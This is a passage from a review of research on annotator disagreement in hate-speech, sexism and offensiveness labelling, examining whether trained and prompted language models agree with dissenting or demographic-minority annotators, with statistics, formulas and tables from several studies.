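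Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can erase minority predictions that individual outputs have learned. They did not test weighted panels or report how well each output predicted its own annotator. The third model may therefore have learned the dissenters' judgements and lost them only when its outputs were averaged.

### How well trained models predict dissenters

Broader evidence suggests that the problem begins before the last step. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and scored the predictions against each annotator's own ratings. The algorithms included the design with one output per annotator, but no prompted language models.

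Predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of the squared rating range (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 3.3%), or 0.4 squared points on a scale from 1 to 5. The amount of data an annotator had contributed made no significant difference. Careless annotators also disagree with others and are hard to predict, so it is unclear how much of the extra error involves sincere dissent.

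In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. Their model, which predicted each annotator's label, gave outvoted labels a lower probability than majority labels. The order reversed on posts where a second model, trained on majority labels, gave the majority label a probability below 0.5. Anand and colleagues see this as evidence that their model learned from minority votes. In the two datasets with only two labels, however, the second model must also have given the outvoted label a probability above 0.5 on those posts. The reversal could therefore come from the text of the posts rather than from anything the first model learned about individual annotators.

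### Evidence that the disagreement was not mere error

HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights of each pair of annotators on posts that some had labeled hateful and others offensive. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

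Muhumuza and colleagues also stress that 73.1% of the pairs with different labels had an overlap of at least 0.3. That threshold is low, because *HateXplain* (2020) reports an average overlap of 0.36 for words picked at random. The average overlap of 0.586 is more informative.

The overlap suggests that most annotators read the posts and noticed the same words, but it doesn't rule out every kind of error. An annotator who highlighted an obvious slur and then chose carelessly between "hateful" and "offensive" would produce the same overlap, and so would one who misunderstood the definition of hate speech.

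### Sexism in three Arabic dialects

*What Majority Labels Hide*, a November 2026 study by Alaa Bazaid and Arkaitz Zubiaga, offers a better check on error because its annotators judged some texts twice. The researchers collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether every comment in that dialect was sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of the comments.

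When 96 comments came up again in later sessions, annotators repeated their earlier answer 93.4% of the time on average. That would correspond to accidental answers about 3.4% of the time. If these slips were independent and equally likely on every comment, a panel of three would disagree because of them on only about 10% of comments. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect annotators' settled judgements.

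Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic models related to BERT on majority labels, on soft labels, and with one output per annotator. Their results mostly match those on HateXplain. Models trained on majority labels made more errors on disputed comments, and neither soft labels nor separate annotator outputs clearly changed macro F1.

The study adds that soft labels can move a model's predictions away from the annotators' votes on unanimous comments. The researchers measured the distance between the share of annotators who chose "sexist", *s*, and the model's probability, *ŝ*, as 2|s − ŝ|. For example, if training on soft labels lowers a model's probability from 0.95 to 0.75, the distance falls from 0.57 to 0.17 on a comment that two of three annotators labeled sexist, but rises from 0.10 to 0.50 on one that all three labeled sexist. In the trained models, soft labels brought predictions closer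 to the annotators' votes on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six.

Unlike on HateXplain, giving each annotator a separate output did not make the majority decision worse on the Arabic data. Each output was trained on about 1,500 comments in its dialect, far more than the minimum of 50 posts on HateXplain. The model also had to combine only three outputs, one for each of the three people who had also labelled the test comments.

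### Trained and prompted models agree with different dissenters

Bazaid and Zubiaga also prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with the annotators' definition of sexism and some labelled examples. Its macro F1 on the three dialects combined was 0.799, close to the 0.771 of the better of the trained models, but the prompted and trained models made opposite errors.

GPT-5.6 Terra had its highest error rate on comments that only one of the three annotators had marked as sexist. It marked 51% to 59% of these as sexist, so it agreed with that annotator more often than with the other two. The trained models had their highest error rates on comments that two annotators had marked as sexist. They marked 31% to 56% of these as not sexist, in agreement with the third annotator.

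On the Moroccan panel, GPT-5.6 Terra, the prompted model, was closer to the majority than to the likely minority annotator, so it did not always agree more with dissenters. That annotator used the label sparingly, marking 35% of the test comments as sexist, while the other two marked 53% and 54%. The vote counts imply that this annotator was outvoted on at least 46% of the comments that divided the panel. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with this annotator on 73% of comments and with the other two on 83% and 85%. The better of the trained models agreed with each of the three on 75% to 76%.

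Training probably explains much of the contrast. A model that learns from thousands of a panel's labels also learns how often the panel uses each one. The trained models marked between 0.91 and 1.10 times as many comments as the majority did, while GPT-5.6 Terra marked 1.14 to 1.49 times as many. A prompted model relies more on a threshold from its earlier training, which a prompt may barely change. When the annotators' own definition of sexism replaced a broader one, GPT-5.6 Terra's false alarms fell by only about 13%. A low threshold would bring a model closer to dissenters who readily apply a label, as may have happened with the moral labels in the 2025 study.

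The small classifiers often missed statements about women's proper role and generalisations inside longer comments, perhaps because models trained on a few thousand comments depend on explicit wording. If so, they would agree with annotators who mark only the obvious cases. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised more of the implicit sexism but also marked religious advice as sexist, such as a comment that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. Of the 35 pieces of religious or modesty advice that it alone wrongly marked as sexist, all three annotators had considered 23 not sexist, so no annotator agreed with the model on those.

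Examples from a single annotator did not reliably help GPT-5.6 Terra either. With eight examples of one person's labels, it predicted the labels of individual Saudi and Egyptian annotators better than it did with examples of majority labels. But its error rate on the Moroccan annotators, who differed most in how often they used the label, rose from 20.6% to 23.7%.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on the labels, because the models also differ in other ways, such as size and pretraining text. Researchers could isolate it by training one large model on a panel's majority labels and comparing it with the same model when only prompted. If the trained model agreed less with dissenters who mark many comments and more with those who mark few, the panel's labels would be the cause.

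## Do models match annotators from demographic minorities?

When members of a small social group judge texts differently from other annotators, the majority will often outvote them, so models that tended to agree with dissenters might also agree more with such groups. Several studies have compared models with annotators who stated their race, gender or education, and none found that models generally agree more with demographic minorities. The most consistent result is that models tend to match Black annotators less well than White ones, although part of that gap comes from how researchers measured it.

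### Early studies of offensive comments

Much of this research uses POPQUORN, a dataset from Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023). In one part, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), with about nine ratings per comment. The annotators matched the American population in sex, age and race. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White annotators, and Hispanic annotators rated them about 0.30 points lower. Men and women did not differ significantly. Agreement was low overall (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29), so race poorly predicts how an annotator will rate a particular comment.

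*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the first comparisons with language models, which seemed to conflict. Sun and colleagues found that models were closest to White annotators and to women on the POPQUORN dataset. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) used the same data and also found a better match with White than with Black annotators, but no effect of gender. On different data, GPT-4's hate speech labels appeared to match those of Asian Americans best.

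That last result hardly counts as a conflict. It comes from *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which recruited volunteers from 87 countries through a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. The study correlated GPT-4's labels with the average label from each ethnic group. The correlations were 0.39 for Asian annotators, 0.38 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, none statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The highest correlation, 0.57, was for Pacific Islanders and Native Australians, who supplied only 27 labels.

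Schäfer and colleagues measured how far a model's rating was from the ratings of individual annotators. On offensiveness, GPT-4o was 0.22 points further from Black annotators than from White ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.19 points further. On politeness, the differences were 0.14 and 0.15. These differences are small on a five-point scale, and demographic traits explained little of the variation in distance.

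### Small differences on four tasks

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. They used the hate speech data from Santy and colleagues, the offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each labelled every text with three prompts. For each human label, the researchers recorded whether the model gave exactly the same label, then used logistic regression to test which annotator traits predicted a match.

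The reported probabilities of agreement range from 0.46 to 0.55 across all groups. They appear to be regression coefficients converted to probabilities, and they are not the shares of labels on which models and people agreed. If they are converted coefficients, 0.5 means no difference between two groups, and 0.55 means that the odds of agreement were about 22% higher for one of them. A model that agreed with 60% of one group's labels would then agree with about 65% of the other's.

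Disagreement among the annotators predicted a match far better than any demographic trait did. Brown and colleagues measured it by label entropy,

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x) / log n

where p(x) is the share of annotators who chose label *x* and *n* is the number of labels. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and rises as the votes spread out. But its predictive power is largely a matter of arithmetic. On a yes-or-no question, a model can agree with all the annotators if they are unanimous but with only half of them if they are evenly split, whatever it answers. The strength of this predictor therefore does not show that demographic differences are unimportant. The researchers also ran the regressions without entropy, and the demographic results remained largely the same.

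A more serious limitation is that they compared White annotators with everyone else. In POPQUORN, Black annotators' ratings were about 0.29 points higher than White annotators' ratings, and Hispanic annotators' ratings were about 0.30 points lower. Combining both into one "non-White" group partly cancels these differences, so a model could match Black annotators worse than White annotators and the comparison would show little gap.

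The models usually favoured the same side within a dataset, but the side changed between datasets. Brown and colleagues suggest which side the models favour may depend on the annotator pool or the task. The following table uses the counts in their text to compare the make-up of each pool with the direction of the result, a comparison they do not make.

| Task and trait | Larger side of the pool | Side the models agreed with more |
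|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, race | non-White (766 of 1,062) | non-White |
| Hate speech, gender | not men (711 of 1,047) | not men |
| Hate speech, education | no college (614 of 867) | no college |
| Offensiveness, race | White (197 of 262) | White |
| Offensiveness, gender | not men (138 of 262) | not men (significant for GPT-4o mini only) |
| Offensiveness, education | college (171 of 256) | no college |
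| Politeness, race | White (367 of 502) | White |
| Politeness, gender | not men (267 of 503) | not men |
| Politeness, education | college (334 of 489) | college |
| Wikipedia, gender | men (1,913 of 2,893) | men |
| Wikipedia, education | college (1,980 of 2,891) | no significant difference |

Some of the politeness results were not significant either. In nine of the ten rows with a direction, the models agreed more with the larger group, though two of those nine depend on doubtful counts. The models never saw the panels, so the size of a group could not have directly influenced their answers.

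### Who labelled the hate speech data

The three descriptions of the hate speech annotators conflict. Brown and colleagues count 1,082 people and report that 28% of those with a recorded race were White. Alipour and colleagues count 412 people and put the White share at 62%. Santy and colleagues, who collected the data, had 1,096 annotators, but 612 of them did a different task, judging the acceptability of everyday actions. If nobody did both tasks, 484 people annotated hate speech. White annotators gave 59% of the hate speech labels that came from people who stated their ethnicity.

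The original data therefore support Alipour and colleagues' description. Volunteers kept taking part after the first publication, so a later download could contain more people, but this alone is unlikely to have halved the White share. More plausibly, Brown and colleagues counted people who left the question blank as non-White. About 38% of the hate speech labels in the original data came with no ethnicity, yet Brown and colleagues list only 19 annotators with missing information on race. Counting the blanks as non-White would lower the White share of the original labels from 59% to 37%.

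The education figures in Brown and colleagues' text and table conflict. The text gives 253 college-educated annotators and 614 others, but the table puts the 614 in the column that contains the college-educated annotators for every other dataset. The table is probably right, because people with at least a college education supplied 78% of the original labels for which education is known.

With these two corrections, the models agreed more with the larger side in seven of ten comparisons instead of nine. If each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the corrected results are only weak evidence of a pattern.

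The correction for race also affects Brown and colleagues' main conclusion. The hate speech dataset was the only one on which they found that models agreed more with non-White annotators. If many of those "non-White" annotators had not answered the question about race, we can learn little about race from that result. In their two other comparisons by race, both on POPQUORN, the models agreed more with White annotators.

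The models also answered a broader question than the annotators on this dataset. Annotators judged whether a post was hate speech, while the models judged whether it was toxic. A model will answer "yes" more often to the broader question, which raises its agreement with annotators who readily call a post hate speech, whatever group they belong to.

### The gap between Black and White annotators

Alipour and colleagues looked for differences that held across datasets. They combined five collections of offensive or hateful posts, with about 220,000 labels, and asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a smaller open model called Solar the same questions the annotators answered. For each demographic group, they averaged the group's labels on each text and correlated these averages with the model's labels.

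Most differences changed direction between datasets. The models were closer to women in four datasets and to men in the fifth. GPT-4o mini was slightly closer to Hispanic than to White annotators in one dataset and further from them in two others. The only difference that appeared in all five datasets was a lower correlation with Black annotators than with White annotators. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o mini.

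| Dataset | Labels per text | Correlation with Black annotators | Correlation with White annotators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Annotators with Attitudes | 5.3 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| POPQUORN | 8.1 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| NLPositionality | 14.8 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

In the first version of their paper, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) report that the gap was consistent when they averaged the labels. When they took a majority vote within each group instead, Gemini's correlation on Annotators with Attitudes was 0.85 for Black annotators and 0.84 for White annotators.

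The number of labels per text matters because an average of many ratings contains less noise than a single rating. Suppose ρ is the reliability of one rating, meaning the share of its variation that reflects something the annotators have in common. The correlation between a model and the average of *n* ratings is then proportional to

√[nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)]

Pei and Jurgens reported an alpha of 0.29 for POPQUORN, which can serve as a rough value for ρ. The expression is then 0.54 for one rating, 0.67 for two and 0.84 for six. A typical POPQUORN comment had about six ratings from White annotators and one from a Black annotator, though some comments had two or more from Black annotators and others had none. If GPT-4o mini matched individual Black and White annotators equally well, its correlation of 0.67 with the White average would correspond to 0.43 with one Black annotator and 0.53 with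 the average of two. The measured correlation with the Black average was 0.42. The difference in the number of ratings could therefore account for between just over half and nearly all of the gap between the two measured correlations.

The pattern across datasets fits this explanation, since the gap was largest in the two datasets with the most labels per text. Pei and Jurgens found that an older set of offensiveness scores for the same comments correlated at 0.66 with White annotators' averages but only at about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian annotators. They concluded that White people had probably produced the older scores, but averaging could also explain much of the difference.

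### What else predicts agreement

Alipour and colleagues also compared the model with individual annotators' labels, which avoids the averaging problem. They used logistic regression to predict whether GPT-4o mini gave exactly the same label as a particular annotator, which happened about 60% of the time. The odds of a match were 7% lower for Black than for White annotators and 16% lower for Asian annotators. From 60%, this would lower agreement to about 58% and 56%. On this measure, the gap for Black annotators is much smaller than the correlations suggest, and smaller than the gap for Asian annotators.

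The researchers then added three other factors that might explain why a model seems closer to one group:

- **Difficulty:** annotators from one group may happen to receive texts on which everybody disagrees.
- **Sensitivity:** some individuals rate texts as more offensive than others do, whatever their group.
- **Group agreement:** a group whose members disagree with one another is harder to match.

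How often a model matches a group's annotators depends partly on how much those annotators agree with each other. For example, if everyone in one group rates a comment 3, while half of another group rates it 2 and the other half rates it 4, both groups average 3. A model that answers 3 matches everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

A match was less likely on difficult texts and more likely with sensitive annotators and with people who agreed with their own group. Adding these three factors to the regression raised the pseudo-R², which measures how much the predictors improve on a regression without any, from 0.015 to 0.213. This suggests that demographics explain very little. Demographics alone must explain even less than 0.015 suggests, because the first regression also included the dataset, whose coefficients were much larger than those for race or gender. The second regression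 also included the label that the annotator had chosen, which had the largest coefficient of all because GPT-4o mini was more likely to agree with annotators who called a text offensive. Part of the increase therefore comes from the model's general tendency to find texts offensive, not from the three added factors.

After these additions, GPT-4o mini's odds of matching Black annotators were 11% lower than its odds of matching White annotators, compared with 7% lower before. For Gemini, the gap was only about 3% at first and was no longer significant afterwards. These adjusted figures are hard to interpret because the researchers measured group agreement as the distance between an annotator's label and the average label of that person's group. If only one Black annotator rated a text, that average is presumably the annotator's own label, so agreement is automatically perfect. The regression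 then overestimates how likely the model is to match that annotator.

### Comparing whole distributions

An average can hide how much the members of a group disagree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a comment about laws on what women can do with their bodies. Two men rated its offensiveness 2 and two rated it 3. Two women rated it 1, one rated it 3 and one rated it 5. Both groups have an average of 2.5, but the women disagreed much more than the men.

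To capture such differences, the researchers used the earth mover's distance, which treats the two distributions as piles of earth. It is the smallest amount of earth that someone would have to move to turn one pile into the other, multiplied by how far it has to go. Turning the men's ratings into the women's means moving half of the earth from 2 to 1 (0.5 × 1) and a quarter of it from 3 to 5 (0.25 × 2), for a distance of 1. On a five-point scale, the formula is

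EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

where P₁ is the share of ratings at 1, P₂ is the share at 1 or 2, and so on, and Q₁ to Q₄ are the same shares for the other distribution. In the example, the four differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. The largest possible distance is 4, so the researchers report a similarity score of 1 − EMD/4. A model that predicted exactly the men's distribution would score 1 with the men and 0.75 with the women.

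Occhipinti and colleagues applied this measure to 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used the offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN and a collection of tweets rated for intimacy, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each of the five answers. Eleven of the models were base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests.

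When the prompt did not mention demographics, the base models' similarity scores were on average 0.089 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators. The average gap for the instruction-tuned models was 0.047. These gaps are equivalent to moving 36% and 19% of the ratings by one point (each gap multiplied by 4).

The number of annotators also affects this measure. Suppose that half of every group would rate a comment 2 and half would rate it 3, and that a model predicts exactly this. The model scores 1 on a group with many annotators, but only 0.875 on a group with one annotator, whose single rating must be either 2 or 3. This difference of 0.125 is larger than either measured gap, even though the groups hold the same views.

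Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by keeping only one randomly chosen rating per group for each text. The check showed that most of the base models' gaps reflected the number of annotators, and a few gaps changed direction. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank but still favoured White annotators in every model. The researchers therefore draw conclusions from the order of the groups, not the size of the gaps.

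The gap was also smaller on offensiveness, even though Black annotators differed most from the average on that task. The instruction-tuned models' gap there was only 0.023, and three of the twelve models matched Black annotators at least as well as White ones.

All twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to college-educated annotators on politeness, but on offensiveness nine were closest to annotators with a high school education or less. Brown and colleagues had found the same reversal on the same ratings with three other models, which helps to reconcile this study with theirs. The difference depends on the task and does not look like a general lean towards educated or less educated people. A study that used only one of the two tasks would have reported a consistent preference.

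### Naming a group in the prompt

Demographic prompting is an obvious remedy if a model matches some groups less well. The user tells the model whose judgement to give by adding a description such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are Black" before the question. This differs from asking the model to estimate a group's average rating. Occhipinti and colleagues compared each model's similarity score for a group with and without such a description.

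For base models, naming a group improved the match for every group, by 0.014 on average. For instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero, but the match improved for White annotators, men, and people with a high school or college education. It worsened for Asian annotators, women, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black annotators, for whom the score fell by 0.033 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.048).

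The match worsened mostly on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black annotators, 0.035 for both Asian annotators and women, and 0.087 for Black women. On intimacy, the only reliable drop was 0.018 for Black annotators. On politeness, the match did not worsen for any minority group.

How far each profile moved the models' average ratings helps explain why. The table shows these shifts for offensiveness, converted to points on the 1-to-5 scale. If a profile worked perfectly on a model that already rated like the average annotator, the shift would equal the group's real difference from that average.

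| Group in the profile | Group's real difference from the average | Shift in base models | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.10 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.02 | +0.32 |
| Asian | −0.01 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| Women | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.16 |
| Black women | +0.24 | +0.04 | +0.42 |

Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile moves a model towards a stereotype of the group. The strongest evidence is that instruction-tuned models rated comments as more offensive when the profile described a woman, even though women's own ratings were almost the same as the average.

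Exaggeration cannot fully explain why the match became worse for Black annotators. Their ratings were 0.21 points above average, and the profile moved the models' ratings in the same direction, by 0.32 points. A model that began at the overall average would have ended up only 0.11 points too high, closer to Black annotators than before. The match probably became worse because the models' ratings were already high. For example, if Black annotators average 2.2 and a model's average rises from 2.4 to 2.7, its distance from them grows from 0.2 to 0.5.

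The politeness ratings support this explanation. Models rated emails as much less polite than people did (about 2.5 compared with 3.3), and adding a demographic profile tended to raise the models' ratings. This usually improved the match, even when it contradicted the group's real tendency. For example, Asian annotators rated emails as slightly less polite than average, but the Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite. Only five of eleven profiles moved the models' ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed from the average. So an improved score after demographic prompting is weak evidence that a model has learned how a group judges texts.

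Which groups gain and which lose also depends on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rewrote the prompt as an interview in which the model states its own identity, the instruction-tuned models matched all 16 groups less well, including White annotators and men. Only the original wording improved the match with White annotators, while both wordings worsened it for Black annotators.

Schäfer and colleagues had already found that even irrelevant details can change a model's ratings. They told GPT-4o and Claude to answer as a person with a certain height, zodiac sign, house number and favourite colour. Some of the resulting changes were larger than those from demographic profiles, though no detail had a consistent effect. A researcher testing demographic prompting therefore has to compare the new ratings with those of real members of the group, not just show that the ratings changed.

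### Sensitive annotators and Black annotators

None of these studies supports the idea that models agree more with demographic minorities. The evidence that they agree less is limited to Black annotators, and it comes from mostly American data and models from 2023 to early 2026. This gap appears in individual ratings as well as in averages, so it is probably real, but on individual ratings it is a few percentage points of agreement or about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Whether models agree more or less with women, Asian annotators, Hispanic annotators and people without a college education depends on the dataset or the task.

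This is consistent with the 2025 finding about minority annotators, which concerned individuals whose ratings differ from the rest of their panel. In the regression by Alipour and colleagues, the two kinds of minority even had opposite results in the same data. GPT-4o mini agreed more with annotators who rated a text as more offensive than the rest of the panel did, which would be expected if models match people who use a label readily. But it agreed less with Black annotators, who gave higher offensiveness ratings than White annotators in POPQUORN. A model and a group of people can both be quick to call comments offensive and still disagree about which comments are offensive.

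## Asking a model what a group would say, or how a panel would split

In most of the experiments so far, a model gave its own label and researchers checked whose labels it resembled. Researchers can also ask a model to estimate what share of women would find a comment toxic, or what share of a panel would call it hate speech, regardless of its own label. Even a model whose labels usually match the majority's could help dissenters if it reliably predicted where they would disagree.

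### Estimating a group's average judgement

Perspective-taking means estimating how a group would judge a text, rather than giving one's own judgement. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and models do this. The answer in their task is a percentage, whereas in demographic prompting a model answers as if it were one member of a group.

The target is the average judgement of the whole group. If Y_h(x) is 1 when member *h* finds comment *x* toxic and 0 otherwise, the target for group *g* is

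f*(x, g) = E[Y_h(x)], taken over all members *h* of *g*

which is simply the share of the group that finds the comment toxic. Nobody can question a whole group, so the researchers approximated this share for 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people gave their own judgement of each comment. Other people, and the models, then estimated the percentages without seeing any of these labels.

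The expected squared error of an average of *k* estimates has three parts:

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias, or how far the estimates are too high or too low on average. V is the variance, or how much single estimates scatter, and the correlation γ is how much the estimators tend to make the same errors. Adding more estimates shrinks only the last term. For example, if single estimates have a variance of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten of them lowers the variance to 0.022, compared with 0.006 if their errors were independent.

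Suppose that 60% of a group find a comment toxic, and we estimate that share from the label of one randomly chosen member. The label is either 1 or 0, so its expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Averaging the labels of five members reduces the error to 0.24 / 5 = 0.048. A model with a bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 has an error of 0.2² + 0.01 = 0.05, so one estimate from the model is about as accurate as the average of five human labels. Amin and colleagues found a similar result for women's judgements, where a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

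How many human labels a model's answer is worth depends on how divided the group is. If 95% of its members find a comment toxic, one member's label has an error of only 0.0475, and the same model's answer is slightly less accurate than that label. Asking the model again hardly helps, because repetition can reduce the variance of 0.01 but not the squared bias of 0.04. In the 60% example, seven human labels would therefore be more accurate than any number of answers from this model. Models have the biggest advantage when a group is divided and a researcher can afford only a few labels.

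A single GPT model estimate of the percentage of a group who would find a comment toxic also had a lower error than one person's estimate. This was true for women, men and non-binary people, even when the person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate the percentage, while some models overestimated it.

People did worse when they estimated the views of a group they did not belong to, especially when women estimated men's. Amin and colleagues suggest that outsiders may picture an unrepresentative part of the group and also project their own reactions onto it, and that these two biases reinforce each other. If each bias lowers the estimate by 0.1, the total bias is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, twice the sum of the separate squares. The researchers argue that a model's two biases come from different stages of its training and may be less likely to shift the estimate in the same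 direction. They acknowledge that they could not measure the two biases separately.

### Narrow groups and differences between groups

The advantage shrinks for groups that are narrower or less common. Amin and colleagues tested this on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that more than 100 people each rated for safety. All 16 models made larger errors for college-educated women than for college-educated people in general, and even larger errors for college-educated Black or Latino women. The models also generally made larger errors for less common racial groups, for example for Black raters than for White raters.

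Some of this increase may come from noise, because a small group's average rests on fewer raters, as in the comparisons of Black and White annotators. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the error fell for several models when the researchers narrowed the target from Generation Z to Generation Z men, and then to those with at most a high school education. The researchers suggest that the training data may represent these young men well.

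How well models predict a group's answers also depends on the kind of group. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the distribution of people's answers to survey questions, moral dilemmas and other tasks. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than assuming that all answers are equally common. When models predicted a specific group's answers instead of the general population's, the score fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men or women. The researchers picked questions on which groups differed most, so the typical drop is probably smaller.

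A model can also have a low error without telling groups apart. If 70% of men and 80% of non-binary people find a comment toxic, a model that answers 75% for both has a squared error of 0.0025 for each, yet it has detected no difference. Amin and colleagues therefore correlated the estimated difference between two groups with the real difference across all comments.

When men and non-binary people estimated their own group's judgement, the correlation was 0.31. It was only 0.05 to 0.08 for three models that reason before answering (DeepSeek-R1 32B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.1 at its highest reasoning setting). Most of the 19 models did worse than people, and only GPT-5.1 with low or moderate reasoning came close. For women and men, the best models did about as well as people. The human correlation of 0.31 is modest, but with so few non-binary raters, noise would lower the scores of both people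 and models.

This test is more relevant to minority judgements. A model can get a low average error by predicting how toxic most people find a comment. To represent a group that differs from the rest, it has to predict which comments the group rates differently.

### Sending human labels to the groups a model predicts worst

If a model predicts some groups badly, researchers can spend more of their labelling budget on those groups. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, developed a method for this called Perspective-Driven Inference. It estimates a separate average for each group, in four steps:

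1. A language model rates every text.
2. The researchers collect some human ratings at random and record how far the model was from each.
3. A second program learns to predict the model's squared error from annotators' demographic traits, and the researchers collect more ratings where it predicts large errors. They repeat this step in batches.
4. They use the human ratings to correct the model's average for each group.

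If the model's average rating for a group is 2.4, but people in the group rate the sampled texts 0.6 points lower than the model does, the corrected average is 1.8. The correction must also allow for uneven sampling, so a rating with a one-in-four chance of selection counts twice as much as one with a one-in-two chance. Without these weights, the groups and texts sampled more often would distort the result.

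The researchers tested the method on 1,000 politeness ratings and 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, with a budget of 200 human ratings for each task. GPT-5.2 made the largest errors for annotators aged 50 or over. The table shows the average errors for this group in percentage points.

| | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, best of three prompts | 11.5 | 24.5 |
| Corrected with randomly sampled ratings | 13.6 | 5.6 |
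| Corrected with targeted ratings | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Ratings from the group, random sampling | 9.2 | 21.6 |
| Ratings from the group, targeted sampling | 12.2 | 25.8 |

On offensiveness, nearly all the improvement came from using human ratings at all, and little came from targeting. On politeness, targeting did better than random sampling but hardly better than GPT-5.2 with its best prompt. A dozen ratings are too few to correct an average reliably.

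These gains came with larger errors for other age groups. Averaged over all three age groups, the error on politeness was 7.1 points with targeting, compared with 6.4 with random sampling, and the error on offensiveness was 6.0 points, compared with 3.9. For annotators aged 18 to 34, the error on offensiveness rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points, although they lost only about two of their 87 ratings. That loss is too small to explain the increase, so the uneven weights probably added noise. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help the groups that models predict worst, not as a general improvement on random sampling.

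The method does not always send more labels to demographic minorities either. Black annotators supplied more of the politeness ratings under targeting (34.3 instead of 28.8) but fewer of the offensiveness ratings (6.8 instead of 9.0). The reason may lie in what the second program predicts. A model's expected squared error on one person's rating is

(model's rating − group's average)² + variance within the group

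so a model can look inaccurate because it misjudges a group or because the group's members disagree. If half of a group would answer yes and half no, a model that predicts the average perfectly still has an error of 0.25 on each label. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that their method will sample such divided groups more heavily even when the model represents them adequately. They also warn that it gives more work to people from groups that models predict badly, and argue that researchers should tell these annotators so and pay them accordingly.

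### Predicting a split without knowing who is on the panel

Many datasets do not record who the annotators were. A model may still be able to predict which texts will divide them, so that a person can review those texts before a majority vote decides the label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this on five datasets in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* One dataset contains hate speech labels, one contains people's preferences between two chatbot answers, and three come from GoEmotions and cover positive, negative and ambiguous emotions.

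The study compared ordinary chat models answering directly, ordinary chat models answering after a chain of thought, and five reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The largest of the five was trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, with a program rewarding it when its final answer was correct. The other four were trained to imitate its written answers.

The models came in five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The researchers also varied whether the prompt contained five examples and whether the model stated a percentage or chose the most likely label ten times. With three kinds of reasoning, this made 60 settings (3 × 5 × 2 × 2).

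In over 90% of comparisons, the model's predictions were closer to the annotators' split when it stated a percentage than when it chose a label ten times. Repeated choices are a poor measure of the split a model expects, since a model that correctly expects 60–40 should choose the majority's label all ten times, which looks like a prediction of 100–0. They were better only for predicting the majority label.

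### Two measures of disagreement

Ni and colleagues used two measures because a model can succeed on one and fail on the other. If a share *p* of the annotators answer yes, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p). It is zero when everyone agrees and highest, at 0.25, when they split evenly. The first measure, variance correlation, tests whether a model expects the most disagreement on the texts that divide people most:

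VarCorr = correlation between p(1 − p) and p̂(1 − p̂) across texts

where p̂ is the predicted share. The second measure, distributional alignment, is the average distance between the two shares:

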